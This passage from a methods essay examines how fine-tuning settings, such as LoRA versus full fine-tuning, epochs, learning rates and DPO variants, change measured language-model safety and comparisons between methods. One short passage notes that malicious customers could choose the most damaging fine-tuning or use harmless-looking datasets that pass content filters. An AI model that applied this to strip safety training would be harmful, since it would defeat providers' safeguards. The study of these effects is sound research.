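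The evidence on LoRA adapters seems contradictory. Qi and colleagues found LoRA more harmful than full fine-tuning on Alpaca, with harmfulness rates of 25.2% and 16.1%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found the reverse when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response from 6.2% to 75.4%, while after LoRA it was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the share was 71.2% for full fine-tuning and 44.8% for LoRA, so LoRA lost most of its advantage.

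Neither study isolates the effect of the adapter. Qi and colleagues gave LoRA a learning rate five times higher than full fine-tuning and a much smaller batch. Guo and colleagues gave it a rate four times higher and a somewhat larger batch. The higher rates are reasonable because people normally use them with LoRA, but the differences mean that both studies compared whole packages of settings. A developer who has settled on one of those packages can use the result, but it doesn't show whether LoRA itself protects a model.

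### Does longer training help or hurt?

Studies also differ on how the number of epochs affects safety. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for five epochs instead of one, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 16.1% to 13.0% for Llama-2. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues in which harmfulness tended to increase with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own experiments, it either increased or stayed at its raised level.

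Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of experiments on this question in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained each of four models on each of five harmless datasets for five epochs, with four LoRA settings per pairing. The adapter was either small or large, and they attached it either to two kinds of layer or to all the linear layers. They tested every checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses.

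Harm generally rose over the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start, Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average, and Qwen3-4B, which began with a harmful-response rate of 27%, was safer. These curves are equally weighted averages over the four LoRA settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose this mix, and developers may well use a different one.

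Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, saw nearly the opposite pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell from about 5 to 4 early in training and then dropped sharply to below 1. They suggest that a model can tolerate moderate drift in its weights but quickly loses its safety once the weights move beyond a certain region.

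There are at least three possible reasons for the disagreement:

- **An epoch is not a fixed amount of training.** It took about 230 updates in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. For Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at their usual batch size, it took about 470 on the arithmetic dataset GSM8K but only 140 on ARC, a set of school science questions.
- **The learning rates differ.** Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a rate ten times higher than Fraser and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of further epochs depends on this setting: at a rate of 0.00005 harm stayed high however long they trained, while at 0.00002 it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%.
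- **The judges measure different things.** Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, and Llama Guard looks for harmful content in the response. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to Llama-3.2-1B, and the two often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and the fifth epoch, harmful content became rarer while compliance became more common.

The last of these could explain why the two groups reached different conclusions about the same model, Llama-3.2-1B. But the studies differ in all three respects, so we can't say how much each contributes. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that training for more epochs will restore safety with a new model and dataset.

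### How much better settings can help

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". Kim and colleagues dispute this and attribute the loss of safety to poor optimisation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients from several batches before each update). With the best settings, harmful responses fell from 15.96% to 4.62%.

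A low learning rate could keep a model safe simply because the model hardly learns anything. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by training for more epochs where learning was slower, and by checking that scores on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following, stayed about the same. They got the rate down further, to about 2.7%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

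average after step t = η × (average after step t - 1) + (1 - η) × (weights after step t).

The closer η is to 1, the more slowly the average moves away from the original model. η is also one more setting that can differ between versions of the recipe.

The size of Kim and colleagues' improvement depends on the run they compared against. Qi and colleagues had also scored Llama-2 by searching its responses for typical refusal phrases, as Kim and colleagues did. After they trained it on Alpaca with Meta's recommended settings, it gave harmful responses to 5.2% of prompts. Kim and colleagues' figure for Alpaca before tuning was 18.46%. The test prompts may have differed, but it seems that following Meta's recommendations would have avoided much of this damage without any special tuning.

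After fine-tuning on Dolly, Kim and colleagues' model scored 3.88 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Qi and colleagues quote an official score of 6.27 for Llama-2-7B-Chat as Meta released it. Unless the scoring differed a great deal, fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions as well as less safe, and few developers would want to use it.

### Choosing the version by the task

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers have picked their fine-tuning settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas developers pick the settings that make a model best at its intended task. They therefore recommend that researchers choose a task with checkable answers, measure each checkpoint's accuracy on held-out examples, and report the safety of the most accurate one.

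This selection rule defines an estimand. For a given starting model and task, let k* be the version with the highest accuracy among those tried. The effect is then

E[Y(1,k*)] - E[Y(0)],

where Y(0) is the harmful-response rate of the released model and the averages run over starting models and tasks. In VanderWeele and Hernan's terms, this is the effect of a policy, because a rule decides which version each model gets. The policy includes the list of candidates. Here there were twenty for each model and task, from four LoRA settings and five epochs, and a longer list might have produced a different winner.

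Vishnubhotla and colleagues report results for four models on four tasks. Under their rule, plain LoRA raised the harmful-response rate in eleven of the sixteen cases and lowered it in five. Qwen3-4B's rate fell on three of the four tasks, including a drop from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on GSM8K. The two largest increases were for the Qwen models on ARC, where the rates reached 48.7% and 35.8%. Eight of the other nine increases were below 3 percentage points.

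The ARC results are probably an artefact of the judge. The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and after enough training some models answered every prompt with a letter, including the harmful ones. Llama Guard marked many of these responses as unsafe. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help with hiding a murder, and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too. Such errors hardly affect the released model, which answers in sentences. The judge's false-positive rate is therefore higher for the fine-tuned models, so even the direction of the measured effect could be wrong.

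To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. They recommend reporting it alongside every safety score. High perplexity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't tell us the correct rate of unsafe replies. A model that replies "C" to a request for a poison recipe has done no harm, but that reply doesn't show that it has retained its safety training.

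The choice of prompts can also affect the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its original rate on one of the four sets of harmful prompts and above it on another. Choosing the version by accuracy determines which model to test, but not which prompts to test it on.

The estimand is meant to inform a developer who fine-tunes for one task and releases the most accurate checkpoint without testing its safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked in the last epoch, so this developer would tend to release a late checkpoint, after harmfulness had risen and fallen back. If this pattern is typical, studies that always stop after one epoch test many models near their most harmful point and overstate how harmful the released model would be.

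A developer who does test for safety wants to see the results for every candidate checkpoint, because they can give up a little accuracy for a safer one. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to know which versions of fine-tuning customers use. It also has to consider malicious customers, who would deliberately choose the most damaging version. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers might look for datasets that do unusual damage to safety but contain no harmful content, because a content filter would let them through.

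The rule also gives no way to choose between versions when the data have no checkable answers, which is why Vishnubhotla and colleagues left Alpaca out of this part of their study. A general test such as MT-Bench could replace accuracy, but then the chosen version would depend on the test.

With closed models, researchers may not know exactly which version of fine-tuning they are testing. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the trained models were less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Two years earlier, Qi and colleagues had found large increases in harm after fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The models are different, so we can't attribute the contrast to the service alone, but a customer who uploads the same file twice may not get the same procedure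 both times.

### Methods that protect safety during fine-tuning

The simplest protection is a little safety training afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe responses back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, fifty were enough. It may matter that the safety training comes last, since Qi and colleagues mixed hundreds of safety examples into the Alpaca data and still had a rate of about 20%. But they also used a different model and many more Alpaca examples.

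Researchers have also designed versions of LoRA meant to preserve safety. SafeLoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) uses the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. It checks whether each update in a finished LoRA adapter points in a similar direction to that difference. If not, it keeps only the part of the update that does. SaLoRA (Li et al., 2025) tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts.

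A developer can't tell from the original papers which of them works better. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out, the two teams adapted different layers and used different adapter sizes, learning rates and numbers of epochs. The teams also used different harmful questions and different judges. In an invented example, one method cuts harmful responses from 30% to 10% and the other from 12% to 4%. The first achieves the larger reduction, but perhaps only because plain LoRA did more damage under its settings. The second might leave fewer harmful responses only because its questions were easier to refuse.

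Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA against plain LoRA with the same questions and judge. These are some of their results, with the harmful-response rate first and accuracy on the task second:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 5.1%, 45.9% | 5.1%, 48.1% | 6.8%, 44.4% | 6.8%, 23.7% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 6.9%, 68.5% | 3.6%, 74.1% | 7.0%, 76.8% | 5.7%, 77.7% |
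| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 3.2%, 67.8% | 6.7%, 69.9% | 5.9%, 81.6% | 9.7%, 75.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 2.5%, 49.7% | 3.3%, 67.7% | 5.1%, 71.0% | 6.6%, 67.8% |

When each method was represented by its most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA had a lower harmful-response rate than plain LoRA in eleven of the sixteen cases. When SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint was used instead, it had the lower rate in fifteen. The second comparison is biased toward SafeLoRA, because picking the safest of twenty checkpoints would have improved plain LoRA's results too. Choosing the safest checkpoint can also sacrifice a lot of accuracy for little added safety. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it reduced harmful responses by another 0.7 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points.

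Because SafeLoRA corrects a finished adapter, it allows an unusually clean comparison of the same LoRA run with and without the correction, which holds the version fixed. The table doesn't make this comparison, because the most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints may come from different settings or epochs. On Science10k, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 6.7% with SafeLoRA and 3.6% without it, but this doesn't prove that the correction made any particular checkpoint more harmful.

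For Qwen3-8B on Science10k, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had a rate of 6.6%, while the most accurate LoRA checkpoint had a rate of 5.7%. If Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to every LoRA checkpoint, as their design implies, it must have raised the rate of the most accurate one by at least 0.9 points. Without repeats, we can't rule out that a rise this small is noise.

### When the order of methods holds

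Differences in settings would matter less if they changed every method's score without changing which method came first. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) examines this for eleven safety methods that try to stop text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, from producing violent or sexual images. Because the benchmark doesn't cover language models, its results aren't direct evidence about SafeLoRA or SaLoRA, though the same question arises for them.

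They fine-tuned the protected models on harmless images and measured how well the protection survived. For a representative group of methods, they varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Higher rates lowered the robustness scores but did not change how the methods ranked. They take this as evidence that the differences between methods are not due to the choice of one particular learning rate.

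If method A beats method B at every learning rate, then A also has the better average over any mix of learning rates, as long as both methods get the same mix. A could still do worse than B in published results if A's developers tested it at a high learning rate and B's developers tested theirs at a low one. A consistent ranking across learning rates is therefore a reason to trust comparisons that use the same settings for both methods, but not comparisons between papers that used different settings.

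A ranking that is stable across learning rates may still change with other choices. Alam and colleagues also varied which weights they trained, and the order changed. After full fine-tuning, a method called UCE had a robustness score of 0.942 and one called STEREO had 0.383. After LoRA, UCE scored 0.819 and STEREO 0.923. The full fine-tuning also ran for many more epochs, so the reversal may be due to the amount of training as well as the choice of weights. Either way, someone who planned to use LoRA would have chosen the wrong one of these two methods if they had relied on a benchmark that used only full fine-tuning.

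The scores are hard to interpret. Alam and colleagues define robustness as 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A model whose harmfulness doesn't change therefore scores 0.5, and a score above 0.5 means that fine-tuning made the model safer. Many of their scores are above 0.5, which doesn't fit well with their account of a general collapse in safety. This doesn't affect the order of the methods, because the score always falls as d rises.

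### What "fine-tuning lowers safety" can mean

The claim that ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe could mean that some ways of fine-tuning on harmless data make some models less safe. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, and later studies have confirmed it with other models, datasets and seeds. This is reason enough to test a model again after fine-tuning, even if the data were harmless.

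Ordinary fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. Kim and colleagues' model gave no harmful responses after training on 15,000 ORCA examples, and Qwen3-4B became much safer after training on arithmetic. Kim and colleagues' Dolly results are weaker evidence, because better hyperparameters reduced the damage without removing it. But these results show that an estimate of the damage from one set of hyperparameters can be several times too high for a developer who uses another.

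Most readers probably take the claim to mean that fine-tuning usually lowers safety, or does so on average. Whether that is true depends on how often developers use each version of fine-tuning, which none of these studies measured. They used a few popular datasets, mostly small open models, and settings from official guides, software defaults or the researchers' own choice. An average of their results would reflect how researchers who study fine-tuning do it, which may be quite different from how companies fine-tune models for their own products.

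Qi and colleagues ran one epoch of full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using Meta's recommended settings and the Alpaca dataset with its safety-related examples removed. The share of the model's responses that received the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A developer using a different model, dataset or learning rate can't infer the size of the effect from this result, or in some cases even its direction.

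## DPO and its rivals: best version, average version, or best within a budget

Since Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, many researchers have proposed changes to it, and they usually report that their own method does better. But which method does better can depend on whether the two are compared at their best settings or at ordinary ones.

### How the methods work

Each training example for DPO has a prompt x, a better response y_w and a worse response y_l. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to the prompt, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO. The margin for the pair is

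m = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] - log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

It starts at zero and grows as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

-log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)).

The setting β controls how quickly a pair's effect on training fades as its margin grows. When the margin reaches 20, the pair has about 24% of its initial effect with β = 0.1, the default, and 90% with β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model.

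SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory and computation according to *AlphaPO* (2025). It also divides each response's log-probability by its length and sets a target margin, γ, between the better response and the worse one. Length-normalised DPO is a compromise that keeps the reference model but divides by length.

ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, where a response's odds are its probability divided by one minus that probability. It adds an SFT loss on the better response, so supervised training and preference training happen in a single stage, again without a reference model. ASFT also uses odds and a single stage, but it raises the odds of the better response and lowers the odds of the worse one separately, without comparing them.

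### Best runs and ordinary runs

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked which method a developer should pick if they can't run a large search for good settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on preference pairs from a safety dataset called SafeRLHF. They then used a reward model to score the trained models' answers to prompts from a second dataset, HH-RLHF. The scores therefore measure the general quality of answers to safety-related prompts, not the rate of harmful responses.

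They tried every combination of four learning rates, one or three epochs, and these settings:

| Method | Values of β | Values of γ | Runs in the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | none | 40 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | none | 48 |
| SimPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 192 |

At their best, the three methods scored about the same. The best DPO run had a mean score of 1.6, and the best runs of length-normalised DPO and SimPO were only 0.3% and 2.7% higher. Ahrabian and colleagues also took the run at the 75th percentile of each grid, which beats three-quarters of the other runs, and compared the methods prompt by prompt. These are the shares of prompts on which each method's answer scored higher:

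| | Best runs | Runs at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1% to 47.5% | 54.3% to 44.3% |
| Length-normalised DPO against DPO | 49.5% to 49.0% | 51.8% to 45.7% |
| SimPO against length-normalised DPO | 51.1% to 46.4% | 50.1% to 47.3% |

DPO's performance drops much more than that of the other two methods when the settings are good rather than optimal. Many DPO runs also produced models worse than the supervised model they started from. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that SimPO is the best starting point of the three, mainly because it depends less on its settings.

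The choice of grids makes this conclusion less secure. DPO's largest β is fifty times its smallest, while SimPO's is two and a half times its smallest. Ahrabian and colleagues took the ranges from earlier work, and SimPO's developers had already narrowed theirs. DPO might look more fragile partly because it was tested over a wider range of settings. Lower values of β generally gave DPO better but more variable scores, so leaving 0.3 and 0.5 out of the grid would probably have improved the score of DPO's typical run.

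The comparison of best runs has a different weakness, which is that SimPO had 192 runs and DPO had 40. Even if the two methods were equally good, we would expect the best of 192 runs to score a little higher than the best of 40, and this could easily explain SimPO's small lead among the best runs. The 75th percentile doesn't have this problem, since adding more runs of the same kind leaves it roughly unchanged.

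### ORPO after a separate supervised stage

Settings such as β are fairly minor choices. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, changed more of the training procedure. They suspected that ORPO and ASFT did worse than DPO because they train in a single stage, not because of how they compare responses.

The main outcome was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, corrected for judges' tendency to favor long answers. It measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, not how safe it is, so a method that scores well could still leave a model willing to help with harmful requests.

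They started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used the same dataset, UltraFeedback, for supervised and preference training:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, applied to the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Original loss, after a separate supervised stage | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Preference part of the loss only, after a separate supervised stage | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO after the same supervised stage scored 23.4%. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so ORPO's small lead over DPO means little. On ArenaHard, another test of instruction following, DPO led 17.5% to 15.3%.

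In the middle row, adding a supervised stage did not help ORPO while the SFT term stayed in its loss. The score went up only when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed that term. They argue that the term is redundant because the preference part of the loss already rewards the model for making the better response more likely. The best learning rate was also twenty times lower for the new version of ORPO than for the original. ORPO's improvement therefore followed several changes made together, not just the addition of a supervised stage.

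Next they multiplied the log-odds in ORPO and ASFT by a β, which the original losses lack. On the same benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. When they trained the smaller Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4.

Setting β = 1 gives back the original loss, and the values tested included 1, so the best result across them could not be worse than the original. It is unsurprising that tuning helped, but the gain for ASFT was surprisingly large, which suggests that earlier comparisons had tested ASFT at a very bad setting.

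### Pairwise and pointwise methods

With every method now in the same two-stage form, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight of them. Four are pairwise, which means that their loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

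| Method | Type | Best run, 3B model | Best run, 8B model | Mean of best three runs, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
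| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the group averages differed by 5.1 points. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference, so a gap this large would come up by chance once in 70 times (p = 0.014). On the 3B model, the difference was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057), though the pairwise methods still led by about 1.5 points on two other measures, and a third showed no difference.

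Gorbatovski and colleagues have a tentative explanation. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise one. Pointwise training may therefore use some of a model's capacity to shift scores without improving their order. This would matter most for tasks of moderate difficulty, since a model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little for either kind of method on very hard ones. They found the expected pattern in tiny neural networks trained on artificial data, but it may not hold for an 8B language model.

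The pairwise methods rank differently in the last two columns of the table. ORPO has the best single run on the 8B model but the lowest mean over its best three. Even DPO, whose best run is the worst of the four, has a higher mean. Differences of a point or so between these methods could be noise, so I wouldn't rely on either order. But someone who read only the column of best runs would choose ORPO, and might not realise how much worse it does when its settings are slightly off.

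The amount of supervised training can also change the ranking. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 3% of the supervised data, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO but still worse than DPO and IPO.

### Is the new version still ORPO?

A version of ORPO with a separate supervised stage may not count as ORPO. Its developers presented it as a "monolithic" method, and anyone who chooses it to avoid a separate supervised stage wouldn't use a version that needs one. The best version without that stage scores 14.8%, which is 8.6 points below DPO.

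The added β is easier to accept, because the original loss is the special case β = 1. We could say that ORPO always had this setting and nobody had thought to change it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues say they introduced the changes to make comparisons consistent, not to propose new methods. They mainly wanted to know whether one kind of loss works better than another when the rest of the training is the same. The modified ORPO is the right one to test for that purpose, but a developer deciding whether to replace DPO with the published version of ORPO needs a test of the original.

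If we count more and more changes as versions, the methods eventually overlap. The modified ORPO and SimPO both compare length-normalised probabilities without a reference model, and both multiply the result by β. ORPO differs by using odds instead of probabilities and having no γ. Calling the step from the old ORPO to the new one a change of version, but the smaller step from the new ORPO to SimPO a change of method, would need a reason. I don't think there is a correct boundary between a version and a method, but readers of a paper that reports "the effect of ORPO" need to know which versions it counts as ORPO.

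### Three estimands

Even after we settle which versions count, we can compare two methods in at least three ways, each with its own estimand. We assume that higher scores are better and that the starting model is fixed.

The *best version* estimand is the highest value of E[Y(a,k)] over all versions k of method a. It describes what the method can achieve with the right settings, which is what a large laboratory wants to know if it has the resources to search until it finds them.

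The *average version* estimand is Σ_k g(k) E[Y(a,k)], where g(k) is the share of runs that use version k. It is the same average as for a chosen mix of surgeons, and it suits a developer who will train once with settings drawn from g. Averaging over a grid gives every point the same share, whether or not anyone would use it.

The third estimand is the *expected best of n tries*. Most developers try a few versions and keep the one with the highest score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a way to estimate the result from runs that researchers have already done. Sort the N observed scores from lowest to highest and call them v(1), v(2), ..., v(N). If a developer draws n versions at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that all n score v(i) or lower is (i/N)^n. The chance that the best of them is exactly the i-th is therefore (i/N)^n - ((i-1)/N)^n. Weighting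 the scores by these chances gives

expected best of n = Σ_i v(i) [(i/N)^n - ((i-1)/N)^n].

Take an invented example in which method A has three versions that score 60, 70 and 90, and method B has three that score 76, 78 and 80. For n = 2 the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so A's expected best is (60 + 3 × 70 + 5 × 90)/9 = 80.0. The same calculation for other numbers of tries gives:

| Tries | A | B |
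|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 79.7 |
| No limit | 90 | 80 |

B is better for a developer who trains once, and A is better for anyone who can try two or more versions. The first row shows each method's average version, with all versions weighted equally, and the last row shows its best version. The rows differ in the number of tries, or *tuning budget*.

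Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real experiments. They tuned a simple logistic regression and a neural network to sort film reviews into five grades, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for fewer than about ten tries, and the neural network did after that. They also re-examined an earlier finding that using a language model's features as they are works better than fine-tuning them. In their setup, this was true for budgets between about six hours and a day of computing, but fine-tuning was better with ten days.

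On average, the best of n random runs outranks a share n/(n + 1) of all possible runs, which is three-quarters when n = 3. Ahrabian and colleagues' second comparison, which uses the 75th percentile, is therefore roughly a comparison between developers who each try three random settings from the grid. If so, most small teams should pay more attention to it than to the comparison of best runs.

### Limits of the formula

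Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives too low a figure on average, for two or more tries, when the N scores are a sample from a larger set of possible settings. The formula allows the same score to come up twice, while a developer drawing from a large set would almost always get new settings. Their correction counts only draws without repeats, and replaces the weight on v(i) with

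C(i-1, n-1) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. With the three scores from the example and two tries, the corrected figures are 83.3 for A and 79.3 for B, compared with 80.0 and 78.9 before. A gains more because its scores are further apart. The winner is the same here, but in simulations that Tang and colleagues based on real results, the original formula sometimes put the wrong one of two models ahead. The usual way of calculating 95% confidence intervals for it also failed badly. By 20 tries, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

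Both formulas treat each score as exact, but a run can score highest because its version is good or because it had a lucky seed, and the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. A researcher can check for luck by rerunning the winning version with new seeds and testing it on new prompts.

The formulas also assume that developers choose versions by the score we care about. If developers choose by capability alone, as under Vishnubhotla and colleagues' rule, we can sort the versions by capability and average their harmful-response rates with the same weights. Suppose A's three scores of 60, 70 and 90 measure capability, and these versions give 3%, 4% and 10% harmful responses. The expected rate is then 5.7% for one try, 7.2% for two and 9.2% for five, so in this example more tuning makes the released model both more capable and more harmful.

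### When authors tune only their own method

Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in papers that propose a new method. The authors search for the best settings for their own method and run the older one at its defaults. If a is the new method and b the old one, the difference they report for a given starting model is

Y(a,best) - Y(b,default) = [Y(a,best) - Y(b,best)] + [Y(b,best) - Y(b,default)].

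The first bracket compares the two best versions. The second is what the old method would have gained from tuning, which can't be negative. So the practice favours the new method if the claim is about best versions, and also if it is about default settings, since only the new method is tuned.

In the invented example, suppose the default version of A scores 70 and the default version of B scores 76. If A's developers write the paper, A wins 90 to 76. If B's developers write it, B wins 80 to 70. Both groups could get these results honestly and without making mistakes.

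A default may be reasonable for the setting in which its developers chose it and poor elsewhere. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) compares a new method with DPO on small and medium datasets. It adapts DPO's learning rate and number of epochs to the size of the dataset but keeps β at the default of 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for DPO's best β in six combinations of model and task. The best value was 0.1 in one combination and ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 in the others. We can't tell from this whether another β would have helped DPO in the 2025 comparison, but we also can't assume that the default was the best choice.

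Unequal tuning confounds comparisons that pool results from many papers. A method's inventors are more likely than other people to run it, and also more likely to tune it carefully. Being the inventor is thus a common cause of method and version, as the health plan was for surgery. If only the inventors have tried a new method, no statistical adjustment can make up for the missing outside runs, so someone else has to train models with it.

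Readers often can't tell how unequal the tuning was. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers with experiments from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three-quarters reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried. Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting that number, the ranges searched, the rule for choosing the best setting, and the best result expected for each number of tries.

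They also point out that unequal budgets don't always invalidate a comparison. If the method with fewer tries wins, more tries would only increase its lead, but if the method with more tries wins, the extra tuning might be the reason. On the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues' main grid had 36 runs for NCA, 24 for ORPO, 18 for DPO and 7 for SimPO. NCA lost to all three by more than three points despite having the most tries, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain why it lost.

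SimPO had received more tuning than its seven runs suggest. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it and kept the ratio of γ to β that its developers recommend, because those developers had already worked with the same datasets and a model of the same size. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully measure this kind of prior experience. Giving each method the same number of tries therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, especially between a new method and one whose good settings are already widely known.

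## The same methods on different starting models

A developer choosing a safety training method often has to rely on experiments with other people's models. The results may not hold for the developer's own model, because the methods may work differently on different models or the researchers' settings may have suited one model better than another.

### Is the starting model a subject or a version?

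If a developer already has a starting model and needs a method for making it safer, the model is the subject of the treatment, like a patient. If a developer is planning a new product and can choose both the model and the method, the model is part of the treatment and the product is the subject.

The two developers need to estimate different quantities, because released models differ a great deal in safety before anyone trains them further. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) tested four released models on 330 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B responded safely to 94% and Mistral 7B to 55%. The developer of the new product could gain 39 percentage points by choosing Llama over Mistral. The developer who already has a model needs to know how the methods compare on the same model, so that differences between models cancel out.

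Mixing up these estimands can make a method look better or worse than it is. For technical reasons, Taraghi and colleagues could not run DPO on Gemma 7B, the model whose safety declined most. If we averaged all the SFT runs and all the DPO runs, only the SFT average would include Gemma. A fair comparison has to leave Gemma out, so it applies only to the other three models.

VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates two ideas that researchers often confuse. If S is the starting model, there is *effect modification* when

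E[Y(a) - Y(b) | S = s] ≠ E[Y(a) - Y(b) | S = s'],

and *interaction* when

E[Y(a,s) - Y(b,s)] ≠ E[Y(a,s') - Y(b,s')].

Effect modification means that a treatment's effect differs between groups as we find them, while interaction means that the effect would change if we set S ourselves. In one of VanderWeele's examples, a drug for high blood pressure works differently in people with different hair colours because hair colour is associated with a gene that affects how well the drug works. Dyeing someone's hair would not change the drug's effect, so there is effect modification by hair colour without interaction.

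If DPO works better on a 7B model than on a 3B model, the reason may be the size or something else that the developer did differently for the two models. We can choose a method for those two models without knowing the reason, but we need to know it to predict what DPO will do to a third.

### Averages over recipes

König and colleagues treat the starting model as part of the training recipe, ψ. They define the effect of a change a on an outcome y as

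τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] - E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ∅ means leaving the recipe unchanged. The effect can be different for every recipe. A study that pools many recipes estimates the average of their effects, weighted by how often each recipe appears. This average is correct for every recipe only if the effects are all equal. Otherwise, it can match a particular recipe only by coincidence.

Taraghi and colleagues pooled results in this way. They fine-tuned the four models on harmless conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train only a few added parameters, and varied the dataset, learning rate, number of epochs and choice between SFT and DPO. Across the 235 trained models that still worked properly, the share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. But Gemma became significantly less safe, while Qwen tended to become slightly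 safer and Llama changed little. Mistral often became safer after LoRA and much less safe after a method called P-Tuning.

The average also depends on the mix of methods. Taraghi and colleagues gave the four methods roughly equal weight. Of the about 50,000 adapters they examined on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, 96% used LoRA, one of the two safer methods in their experiments. An average weighted by actual use would probably be better than -2.58, and might be positive.

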